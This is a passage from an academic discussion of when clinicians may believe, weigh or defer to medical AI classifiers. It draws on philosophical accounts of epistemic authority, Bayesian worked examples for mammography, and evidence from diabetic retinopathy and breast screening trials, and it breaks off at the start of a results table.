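Kerasidou and Kerasidou draw on Dylan Popowicz, who argues that a doctor has authority because she has mastered a good method of inquiry, not because she holds many true beliefs. She can tell a patient what counts as a good reason, what state the evidence is in and how to answer a question. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medicine's method is to look for causes and general explanations, whereas machine learning finds correlations that hold in a particular dataset. They conclude that as long as the aim of medicine is to explain why something is so as well as to establish that it is so, AI can't be an epistemic authority in medicine and should be treated as one of the doctor's tools.

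They reply to London that medicine does contain many gaps in causal knowledge, but that researchers treat them as gaps and try to close them, for instance through randomised trials. Accepting a result merely because it works, they argue, would mean acting on practical reasons rather than on reasons for thinking it true.

The last step is doubtful. "It works" is no reason to believe a classifier's calls if it means that the classifier saves money, but it is a reason to think the next call true if it means that biopsies have usually confirmed earlier ones. Their own account of medicine's method also allows for this kind of reason. They identify evidence-based medicine as the main form of that method today, and it ranks randomised trials at the top and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom. A classifier that has passed careful trials has passed the kind of test ranked highest. On Popowicz's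 view, authority comes from the practice, so the doctors and statisticians who ran the trials could give the result some of that authority.

Their argument does show that a classifier can't do everything a medical authority does. It can't tell a patient whether the evidence for screening is good, or what would count against its own diagnosis. But a clinician can still be justified in believing its output, because people form justified beliefs from thermometers and blood tests every day without regarding them as authorities. Kerasidou and Kerasidou, who call AI tools important and useful, need not disagree.

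### Understanding the result and explaining it to the patient

Access to evidence, the step from test images to new ones, and the weight of rare errors all bear on whether a clinician may believe an output, but several of these disputes are about something other than justified belief. When Kerasidou and Kerasidou ask medicine to find out why things are so, they are asking for understanding. A radiologist can justifiably believe that a woman's risk is 13% without understanding what in the image led to that figure. Understanding would still help the radiologist allow for the biopsy scar, and it might teach her a sign of cancer that nobody had noticed.

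The duty to explain is a separate matter because clinicians owe it to patients. Hildt connects explanation with informed consent and the freedom to make one's own choices, because someone faced with an unexplained output can decide only whether to rely on it. Durán and Jongsma argue that patients instead need an account of their options, with the risks and side effects of each, and that a doctor can give this without explaining the algorithm. Doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners, though few could fully describe how the scanners work. A woman recalled after a mammogram will mostly want to know how likely she is to have cancer and what happens next, but if she asks why the classifier flagged her scan, the radiologist may have to admit that nobody knows.

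Durán and Jongsma also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. They imagine an algorithm that reliably predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Two doctors both want to keep the babies safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both may be equally justified in believing the prediction, and explaining how the algorithm reached it would not settle which of them is right.

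Even approximate explanations may still affect how well people use a classifier. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that they can improve users' working understanding of an opaque system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Hildt describes a model in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a cardiac arrest, but gave no explanation. On recorded calls, it had been faster than the dispatchers and had missed fewer arrests. In a randomised trial, however, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, apparently because dispatchers tended to disregard the alerts. Nobody has studied why. The lack of any explanation may have contributed, as may the false alarms, which were more frequent among the model's alerts than among the dispatchers'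 own. If the false alarms were the reason, the dispatchers were responding to evidence about the model's reliability, and explaining how it worked would not have removed their reason for doubt.

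## If the classifier is more accurate than the clinician, should its verdict replace her judgment?

Suppose a radiologist has good evidence that a classifier reads mammograms more accurately than she does. She thinks an image is normal, but the classifier marks a mass. She may be justified in relying on the classifier, but she still has to decide what to do with her own reading. She could drop it and adopt the classifier's verdict, or she could weigh the verdict against what she saw. Philosophers have long debated the same choice about deferring to human experts. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons, while on the total evidence view it is one strong reason among her others.

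Linda Zagzebski gave the best-known defence of preemption in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), modelling it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons instead of being added to them. The radiologist can still see the even tissue that made her think the image was normal, but she no longer counts it for or against cancer. Her new reason also doesn't depend on what the verdict is, so she would have had the same kind of reason to believe the image was normal if that had been the classifier's verdict.

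### The track-record argument

Raz's argument for preemption, which Zagzebski adopted, compares error rates. Suppose a radiologist reads every mammogram herself but gives the classifier's call extra weight, so that it changes her mind in some of the cases where they disagree. Her error rate falls to the classifier's in the cases where she follows it, but where she still contradicts it, she makes mistakes as often as before, which is more often than the classifier does. She can therefore match its record only by following it every time.

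The weak point in the argument for replacing her judgment is the assumption that her error rate is the same in every group of cases. When two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the more accurate reader must be right in most of their disagreements overall. But the clinician may still be right in most disagreements of one kind, such as those where the classifier finds cancer and she doesn't. If she knows this, she can be more accurate than the classifier by overruling it only in those cases.

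### The verdict as a defeater

Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of preemption in a different way in *Epistemic Authority*, a paper that shares its title with Zagzebski's book. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she gains a reason to believe it too and a reason to think that the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she can. The second reason is an undercutting defeater for her own assessment, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. Learning that red lamps are shining on some widgets similarly undercuts the inference that they are red because they look red.

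In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann illustrates the argument with a pupil named Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein knew about everyday experience and was far better at physics. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she will end up slightly less confident than he was. She is probably wrong to be less confident, because she is either counting evidence he had already counted or weighing it badly. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on something outside his field, or that the same evidence allows several rational answers.

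The condition about unshared evidence matters most in radiology. If a classifier receives only the current mammogram, it can't have taken account of a lump the radiologist felt or of the woman's earlier images. Those reasons keep their weight even on Grundmann's view. It is less clear whether the radiologist's impression of the current mammogram counts as unshared evidence, because the classifier processed every pixel she looked at but may not have used everything in those pixels that bears on cancer. Unlike Sara, who can safely assume that Einstein had considered everyday experience, the radiologist can't safely assume that the classifier used the distorted tissue she noticed, because nobody knows which properties of the image it responded to. She therefore needs data on how much her readings add to its outputs.

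### Does an authority need beliefs?

Zagzebski's principle concerns what an authority believes, and a classifier presumably has no beliefs. According to Lange, some accounts of epistemic authority, such as Alvin Goldman's, require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Functionalist accounts, such as Rico Hauswald's, require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange cites Hauswald (2025) for the view that some AI systems might qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", and agrees. He finds it very plausible that AI systems already play this role, and takes this as a point against the accounts that require beliefs.

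Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, however, argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), a reply to Hauswald about large language models, Mizrahi argues that nothing can be an epistemic authority unless it can be held accountable.

This dispute matters less than it seems for how much weight a clinician should give an output, because neither the track-record argument nor the argument from defeat depends on the classifier having beliefs. The first relies only on the classifier's accuracy, and the second only on the idea that its output already reflects the clinician's evidence. The lack of reasons is still a practical disadvantage, as Rudin described. A radiologist can ask a colleague whether he allowed for the scar from last year's biopsy, but with a classifier she has to rely on statistics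 from past cases.

### Combining the two readings with Bayes' rule

Both views can be tested with Bayes' rule. If 1,000 of 10,000 women with symptoms have breast cancer, each woman's probability of cancer is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone reads her mammogram. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91%, so it flags 90% of the women with cancer and 9% of the others. A positive call is ten times as common among women with cancer, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the odds after a positive call, 10 to 9, or a probability of 53%.

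The radiologist is less accurate on both measures, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 90%. She calls the image normal for 27% of the women with cancer and 90% of the others, so her "normal" reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. If she reads a flagged mammogram as normal, the estimate becomes

odds of cancer = prior odds × ratio for the output × ratio for her reading, given the output

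The last term, which is easy to get wrong, is how often she says "normal" among *flagged* women with cancer divided by how often she says it among *flagged* women without cancer. It equals 0.3 if, within each of the two groups, women with cancer and women without it, her chance of saying "normal" doesn't depend on the classifier's call. Two readings of one image are rarely independent in this way, because both readers can miss the same faint tumour or mistake the same harmless cyst for cancer. If she says "normal" for 24% of the flagged women with cancer and 30% of the flagged women without it, the ratio is 0.8, and her reading is weaker evidence against cancer than it would be at 0.3.

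| Women in the group | With cancer | Without cancer | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier positive | 900 | 810 | 53% |
| Classifier positive, radiologist "normal", readings independent | 243 | 729 | 25% |
| Classifier positive, radiologist "normal", readings overlap | 216 | 243 | 47% |
| Classifier positive, radiologist "normal", her reading adds nothing | 270 | 243 | 53% |

These invented numbers illustrate how the two philosophical views are related. In the last row, the radiologist says "normal" for 30% of the flagged women whether or not they have cancer. Her reading therefore has a ratio of 1, and she should ignore it, as preemption requires. Preemption is thus the limiting case of the total evidence view in which a person's own reading adds nothing once she knows the classifier's output. The classifier's greater accuracy does not establish that this is true of a particular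 radiologist and classifier, so it has to be tested empirically.

The numbers also show why the track-record argument fails as a general proof. Following the classifier every time produces 100 missed cancers and 810 false alarms, or 910 errors in total. The radiologist alone would make 1,170. But if the readings are independent and she overrules positive calls whenever she reads the image as normal, errors fall to 424. The classifier is right more often across all their disagreements, by 1,062 to 802, but when it finds cancer and she doesn't, she is right in 729 of 972 cases. If the readings overlap as in the third row, the same policy leaves 883 errors, only slightly fewer than following the classifier every time.

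A defender of preemption can reply that the classifier is not an authority on cases where the radiologist is usually right to disagree with it. That is consistent, but it gives up the original reason for preemption, which was the classifier's better overall record. A hospital would then have to study each kind of disagreement before telling radiologists to defer.

Treatment decisions also shouldn't rest on a count of errors, because counting gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. When the readings overlap, overruling the classifier avoids 243 false alarms but leads to 216 missed cancers, a trade few patients would accept. The radiologist should use her reading to update her estimate of the probability of cancer, then compare that estimate with the action threshold.

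Preemption can still be the safer rule when nobody has measured the overlap. Suppose the third row is correct but the radiologist treats her reading as independent. She will put the woman's risk at 25% when it is really 47%. Philosophers call this mistake double counting, because she treats evidence the output already reflects as if it were new. Ignoring her own reading would have given 53%, which is much closer to the correct figure. But if the readings really are independent, ignoring hers is the worse choice, because it gives 53% when the correct figure is 25%.

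A screening service that stores both readings and follows the women up can calculate the ratio from its own records. The Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues gives a rough idea of such records. Among the women whom the classifier flagged but the first two readers did not, further readers found cancer in about one in 122. This is a minimum, because more cancers may have come to light later. It shows that a classifier can find cancers that two people missed, but also that its positive call is very often a false alarm when two people have disagreed with it.

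### Objections from agreement and from absurd verdicts

Most discussion of preemption concerns disagreement, but some of the strongest objections involve agreement. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger argued that preemption gives poor results when a person and an authority already share a belief. Suppose the radiologist suspects cancer because she sees a mass with a spiky edge, and then learns that the classifier flagged it too. Under preemption, she should now base her belief on the output alone, which means giving up the spiky edge as a reason even though it is a good one and the classifier agrees with her conclusion.

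Jäger's handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (2022) sets out Katherine Dormandy's probabilistic version of this objection. Let *a* be the authority's verdict and *r* a reason of one's own for the same conclusion. Dormandy argues that *a* and *r* together support the conclusion better than *a* alone if they are consistent and logically independent, and neither makes the other less likely. In the example, a positive reading by the radiologist raises the probability of cancer from 53% to 89% if the readings are independent, but only to 55% if they overlap. If her reading adds nothing, the probability stays at 53%, even though *a* and *r* may meet all of Dormandy's conditions. Agreement often strengthens a belief, as Dormandy says, but her conditions do not guarantee that it will.

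Another objection is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully worked out that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly another route at 5,500 feet, and left without explaining why. Bocheński eventually obeyed, but he couldn't know whether the instructor had considered his calculations. Similarly, a radiologist who sees that a classifier has marked a mammogram with an unexplained box may not know whether its output takes account of what she has noticed.

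Constantin and Grundmann allow laypeople to keep their own reasons when they have a method at least as good as the authority's. Jäger discusses their example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson who looks at a clear sky and sees no comet may disagree, because the comet's visibility is no longer a matter for the astronomer's expertise. Jäger objects that the same reasoning would deprive the astronomer of authority even when the layperson does see the comet, which seems odd. The medical equivalent is a biopsy. Once the result arrives, the clinician should rely mainly on it whether it confirms or contradicts the classifier, but a confirmation is hardly a reason to trust the classifier less. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because the clinician can give the biopsy more weight than the classifier's output without drawing any conclusion about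 who has authority.

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject absurd advice. Zagzebski had discussed a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey argues that if the doctor's verdict replaces all of the patient's own reasons, the patient can't recognise that the advice is crazy. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this answer fails because a preempted reason has no weight, so it can't be used against the authority that preempted it. Similarly, if someone has been told that red lamps are lighting some widgets, the fact that the widgets look red can't show that the lamps aren't red, however many widgets there are. Grundmann allows the patient to appeal only to reasons from outside the doctor's special expertise, such as the disagreement of other doctors or a logical mistake.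 He accepts that people must sometimes believe claims that seem outrageous to them, as many claims in physics do.

The comparison with the lamps is less convincing for a mammogram. Under red light, a widget looks red whatever its colour, so its look is no evidence of its colour and has a likelihood ratio of 1. But even among women the classifier has flagged, a mammogram is more likely to look entirely normal to a competent radiologist if there is no large tumour, so the radiologist's impression keeps some weight. If the classifier draws its box around an empty corner of the image, she also has a reason to suspect a software fault or a mixed-up file. Grundmann's caution is more persuasive when the box surrounds tissue that looks ordinary, because a good classifier is meant to find some cancers that people can't see.

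### Deferring by default

Lange argues that these objections apply even more strongly to AI systems than to human experts. A classifier with an excellent record may seem infallible, so its users may assume that its output accounts for everything they know. Users also have fewer signs that something has gone wrong, because a classifier doesn't hesitate or contradict itself in an argument as a human expert might. And a doctor who sets aside her own reasons and defers to an opaque output gets no reasons from it to replace them.

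He therefore defines total evidence deference as treating an output as a reason that adds to a person's own reasoning without replacing it. His practical rule is to defer by default, and to withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds. The table gives an invented mammography example of each condition and compares it with Grundmann's version of preemption.

| Lange's condition | Example | On Grundmann's view |
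|---|---|---|
| The case lies outside the domain in which the system was validated | The woman has breast implants, and the validation study excluded such women | An expert has authority only within a domain |
| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | An audit finds that the classifier often flags surgical clips | Evidence of unreliability can undermine the belief that the source is an expert |
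| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | An equally accurate classifier calls the image normal | Disagreement among experts can be a reason to reject a verdict |
| The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | The radiologist can feel a lump | A verdict preempts only evidence that the expert has considered |

The two views permit nearly the same exceptions, and when no exception applies, the user should defer on both. Suppose the radiologist sees nothing suspicious on a flagged mammogram, has no information beyond the image, and knows that she is less accurate than the classifier. None of the four conditions holds, so on Lange's rule she should adopt the classifier's verdict, as Grundmann would also recommend. Yet by Lange's definition she should combine the output with her own reasons, so his rule and his definition conflict in what may be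 the most common kind of disagreement. Lackey's total evidence view, on which expert testimony is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, fits the definition better. On that view, the woman's risk in the overlapping example would be 47% instead of 53%.

The condition about conflicting authorities is also too narrow. It covers only sources about as reliable as the classifier, but in the second row of the earlier table, a less accurate radiologist's reading lowered the probability from 53% to 25%. A second source deserves weight for the information it adds to the first, and a less accurate source can add a great deal if it makes different mistakes.

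Hauswald had already argued in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* that some weakened versions of preemption can't explain how a layperson and an authority could rationally keep disagreeing. Lange's rule can explain such disagreement when one of his exceptions applies, but not when two readers have interpreted the same image differently.

Even so, Lange's rule has practical advantages. A radiologist can check four conditions in a busy clinic, but she will rarely know the likelihood ratio of her own reading given the output. If the overlap is large, deferring reduces accuracy only slightly. The rule also gives human oversight a purpose besides assigning responsibility, because someone has to notice when an exception applies. Lange adds that this would help clinicians keep their skills. He thinks few current systems meet the standard for default deference, and that medical imaging systems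 with narrow tasks and rigorous clinical validation come closest.

The debate hardly affects a primary-care doctor who can't read retinal photographs. If she has no reading of her own and no other relevant evidence, the classifier's verdict has nothing to replace. Many critics of preemption accept complete deference in such cases. Jäger describes a moderate group, including himself and Dormandy, who think complete deference may be appropriate when a person knows nothing about the question but knows that the authority is highly reliable.

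### What to do when clinician and classifier disagree

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) quotes Bjerring and Busch's view that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should align her verdicts with that source's. He argues that clinicians would have a duty to defer to AI systems that surpassed them, citing Grote and Berens (2020) in support.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes Grote and Berens's position as more cautious. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and a classifier that reach different conclusions about a possible skin cancer, each with similar confidence. They find it hard to say how much weight the dermatologist should give the output without knowing more about how the classifier produced it. Still, they think deferring would seem reasonable, because the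 classifier has probably learned from several experts' opinions.

A dermatologist has good reason to doubt herself when she disagrees with a classifier trained on many experts' opinions, since she may be disagreeing with their pooled judgment. But the classifier can also learn the mistakes those experts share, and a test against the same opinions wouldn't reveal them. If the classifier and the dermatologist are equally confident, that confidence doesn't favour either side. For example, if a positive output has a likelihood ratio of 10 and her independent negative reading has a ratio of 0.1, they cancel out. The patient's probability of disease returns to its original 10%, and the dermatologist has no reason to adopt either verdict outright.

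Many guidelines instead require that a person be able to overrule the machine. Pozzi and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization, among others. They object that such rules let clinicians overrule a system without specifying when they should do so. Under these rules, a clinician may overrule a good classifier because she dislikes algorithms, even if this leaves her patient worse off.

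Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor must give an opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the doctor in charge. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and an AI system can't do. Breast screening programmes already do something similar when they send disagreements to arbitration.

A second opinion helps more when it adds new evidence. In the overlapping example, the woman's probability of disease is 47% after the classifier's positive call and the first radiologist's "normal". If a second radiologist also calls the same image normal, and her reading has a further likelihood ratio of 0.8, the probability falls only to 42%. A negative result from a different kind of test, with an independent likelihood ratio of 0.1, would lower it from 47% to 8%. A second doctor may therefore be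 most useful when she can examine the patient or order another test, though in an emergency there may be no time for either.

Pozzi and colleagues also point out that this rule doesn't prompt a check when the doctor and classifier agree, though both can be wrong. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's belief in a mistaken diagnosis. In the example of the 10,000 women, 81 of the 738 whom both call positive (11%) are healthy if the readings are independent, but 567 of 1,251 (45%) are healthy if the readings overlap. A radiologist who takes agreement as strong confirmation will be badly overconfident in the second case.

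Pozzi and colleagues want to move beyond the choice between deferring, overruling and asking someone else. They describe a 75-year-old patient with sudden breathlessness, a small clot in a lung artery and a history of gut bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. The two may have had different evidence, since the doctor has seen that the patient is stable and has heard his worries about bleeding. They may also have weighed the same evidence differently, or disagreed about how much the risks of a clot and a bleed matter. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement could lead the doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of the drug. They conclude that no standard procedure can handle every disagreement.

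Their distinction between sources of disagreement is useful, but a compromise between two treatments needs its own justification. If one reading suggests 20% and another 60%, an estimate of 40% can be right, but a short course of treatment might be too weak to prevent a dangerous clot and still strong enough to cause a bleed. Their conclusion is also less persuasive for screening, because their case concerns treatment, where patients' values matter a great deal. A programme that reads many thousands of mammograms needs a fixed procedure for disagreements and can use its own records to choose one.

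Some disagreements about a diagnosis don't change what the clinician should do. In the earlier screening example, a positive call from the classifier raised a woman's risk from 0.8% to 13%. If a radiologist then reads the mammogram as normal, and her reading is independent with a likelihood ratio of 0.3, the risk falls to about 4%. That is above the illustrative 2% threshold for recall, so she should still recall the woman. For an action with a threshold of 40%, the decision would depend on how much the two readings overlap. Among the women with symptoms, the clinician should act if the readings overlap and the risk is 47%, but not if they are independent and the risk is 25%.

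## What accuracy must be shown before anyone defers?

Every rule for combining a clinician's reading with a classifier's assumes that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are known, but these values depend heavily on how they are measured. A classifier for diabetic eye disease found 97% of cases in a laboratory test. An almost identical version found 87.2% when staff in primary-care offices used it, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

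### From the developer's own images to a randomised trial

Developers usually set aside part of their image collection, train the classifier on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. A good result on this internal test set justifies believing that the classifier did more than memorize its training images. It is weak evidence of accuracy at other hospitals, because the test and training images share scanners, patients and labelling practices. Some researchers also use the test images to choose the operating threshold, which makes the classifier look better than it is. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and found this fault in three. They also criticise their own earlier classifier, whose area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93 came from the images of a single centre.

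An external retrospective test shows whether a classifier's accuracy depends on the developer's own hospital. Researchers run the finished classifier on archived images from elsewhere whose outcomes are already known. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe one such test on 30,724 Norwegian examinations. The AUC was 0.93, and the researchers estimated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. But archived cases vary less in image quality and patient mix than cases in a clinic. The retinal classifier's fall from 97% to 87.2% probably came partly from using photographs taken by newly trained office staff and from enrolling patients as they arrived instead of selecting them from a collection.

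A hospital can catch such problems with a silent prospective run, in which the classifier processes every new patient's images but clinicians don't see its output. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in PRAIM, a German screening study. The classifier scored the mammograms of 201,079 women whose radiologists were reading without it, and it rated 3,140 of them highly suspicious. With a silent run, a hospital can measure how many of its own patients the classifier flags, how often it fails to process an image and, once outcomes are known, how accurate it is. The hospital can't learn from the run what radiologists would do with the output.

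Reader studies test whether a classifier helps clinicians by having them read the same cases with and without it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one in which a classifier raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time. Such a result justifies believing that the classifier's output can improve readings under test conditions. Those conditions are artificial, since the cases often include far more cancers than a clinic would see and mistakes harm no patients. They may also make the human readers look worse than they are. *ESR Essentials* reports that in reader studies of ordinary mammograms, classifiers working alone had a pooled AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. But the classifiers did only about as well as radiologists when researchers compared them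 with the original readings of consecutive screening patients.

A randomised trial can show how clinicians use the classifier at work and what then happens to patients, which a reader study can't. Screening clinics adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection in the early 2000s, but a large analysis of community practice found that it failed to improve accuracy and made it worse on some measures. Ciurescu and colleagues note that the FDA still clears mammography AI mainly on the basis of retrospective reader studies.

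Earlier studies remain useful after a trial, because the trial usually tests a workflow that uses the classifier rather than the classifier by itself. A programme deciding on a policy should give most weight to the trial, but a radiologist estimating how likely a particular positive call is to be right needs the classifier's own sensitivity and specificity on patients like hers. A large silent run may be a better source for those figures.

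### What counts as a correct reading

All these studies compare the classifier with a reference standard, so any errors in that standard affect the result. Suppose a panel of experts labels 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. A perfect classifier would appear to be 95% accurate, while one that repeated all the panel's mistakes would score 100%. On such a test, "better than experts" can mean only that the classifier agrees with the panel more often than an individual expert does. In the laboratory, the retinal classifier had already reached the limit of what such a test can measure. Its AUC of 0.980 was statistically indistinguishable from a perfect algorithm's, given how much the experts' labels varied.

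One way past the ceiling is to give the panel better information than the classifier has. In the primary-care trial, expert photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a separate scan measured the retina's thickness. The scan found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, only six of whom the experts had identified from the photographs. The classifier gave a positive output for 16 of the 19. This doesn't prove that it detected the swelling, because any diabetic damage beyond the mild stage can trigger a positive output.

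For cancer, a biopsy is a better standard than a radiologist's opinion, but doctors biopsy only women who have been recalled. If the classifier alone flags a woman in a retrospective test or a silent run, nobody investigates, and a real cancer can be counted as a false alarm. Checking whether these women are later diagnosed with cancer corrects some of these mistakes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two people read every mammogram. When researchers ran classifiers on the earlier screening mammograms of women who later had interval cancers, the classifiers flagged 41.2% of them in a British study and 44.6% in a Norwegian one, according to Ciurescu and colleagues. All of those calls would have counted as errors if judged against the original radiologists'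 verdicts.

Follow-up is also imperfect, because a cancer diagnosed two years after a mammogram may not have been visible at the time. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists dense tissue and slow-developing tumours with only minor signs among the causes of interval cancers, alongside radiologists' mistakes. Longer follow-up therefore lowers the measured sensitivity of every reader, human or machine. This is much of the reason Warren and colleagues, who counted cancers for 39 months, found a sensitivity of only 49.2%. That figure is not comparable with one from a study that stopped at two years.

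Short follow-up leads to the opposite error, because cancers that haven't been found yet count as healthy tissue. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of false alarms at a Norwegian hospital, accepted a high-scoring mammogram as cancer-free only after two more negative screening rounds, which could take six years. Few vendors could wait that long before selling a product, so early estimates of a classifier's false alarm rate are likely to be too high.

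### A fixed bar: screening for diabetic eye disease

Even when a classifier's sensitivity is measured perfectly, clinicians must still judge whether it is high enough. One approach is to set a minimum before the study begins. Abràmoff and colleagues did this in their trial of IDx-DR, the retinal classifier that the FDA allows to work without a clinician. Their goals, which they had discussed with the FDA, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for diabetic retinopathy beyond the mild stage.

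The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. The classifier then gave one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or images too poor to judge. The classifier's manufacturer, IDx, paid for the study, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the software and the results until the data were final.

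Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceeded the trial's goals, but the trial was designed to rule out lower values: a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Both confidence intervals are well above those thresholds, though the interval for sensitivity includes values that would miss the 85% goal, such as 83%.

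The counts are more useful to the primary-care doctor. Of the 238 people with a positive output, 173 (73%) had the disease, and of the 581 with a negative output, 556 (96%) did not. The investigators had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, so a smaller share of positive outputs would be right in an ordinary clinic. The 25 missed cases were mostly less urgent. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and the classifier flagged 37 of them, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 86%.

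The doctor should also remember that a negative output doesn't rule out other eye diseases, because IDx-DR tests only for diabetic damage. Six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration received negative outputs. The accuracy figures leave out 33 people whose images the classifier couldn't analyze. Ten of them had the disease it tests for, so a doctor who treated "insufficient quality" as "normal" would be wrong almost a third of the time.

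This trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. That matters less here than it would for a disease where early detection is of doubtful value, because there is already good evidence that finding and treating diabetic retinopathy early prevents blindness. Deference is also easier to justify because the alternative is poor. The doctor usually can't read the photographs, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough.

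Several such systems are now in use. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR is used in over 1,000 clinics by its manufacturer's count, and it picks out patients for referral to a specialist but doesn't give a final diagnosis. A competitor, EyeArt, received FDA clearance in 2020. It had a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease needing referral in 30,405 consecutive English screening episodes, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The same paper describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Newer versions are designed to work with cheaper equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study, at eight primary-care sites, of a successor to IDx-DR that needs only one image per eye from a handheld camera.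 In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), most of them from the company that makes AEYE-DS, report three prospective studies of that system in over 1,200 patients.

### The clinician as the bar

The other approach is to compare the classifier with whoever would otherwise decide. A fixed bar of 85% sensitivity would reject a classifier that finds 80% of cases in a region where the available doctors find 60%, and accept one that finds 86% where they find 95%. Comparing each classifier with those doctors would correct both decisions. The difficulty is choosing what to compare it with. Ciurescu and colleagues estimated from nine studies that mammography classifiers had a sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. They consider this broadly comparable to one human reader and well short of two readers with arbitration,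 so the same classifier could pass in a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram but fail where two do.

By comparing a classifier's accuracy with her own, a clinician can judge whose reading to prefer, but she needs a fixed minimum accuracy to judge whether that reading is good enough to act on. If the classifier finds 60% of cancers and she finds 50%, she has reason to prefer its reading, but she has a better reason to order another test.

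A classifier that saves radiologists' time need not be more accurate than they are, so many studies ask only whether it is not much worse. They set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are prepared to accept, before seeing any results. Let *R* be the rate of some bad outcome with the classifier divided by the rate without it. With a margin of 20%, the study succeeds if

upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for *R* < 1.20

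Failing to find a difference would not be enough, because a very small study would fail to find one even if the classifier were dangerous. The margin has to come from a judgement about how much added risk patients should tolerate. If 1.76 women per 1,000 screened have an interval cancer under the old system, a 20% margin allows up to 0.35 more per 1,000, or 35 per 100,000. Some people would think that too many, and others would accept it if it saved radiologists enough time.

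Margins can also accumulate if a programme tests each new version of its classifier only against the previous one. Two successive versions could each raise interval cancers by just under 20% and still pass, leaving the programme with almost 44% more than it started with. Requiring every version to meet the same minimum accuracy prevents this.

### The MASAI trial

The figures in that example come from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial and so far the strongest test of a classifier in this field. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by the classifier Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that mammograms Transpara scored from 1 to 9 on its ten-point scale went to one radiologist, and those it scored 10 went to two. Transpara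 also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial.

| | With classifier | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
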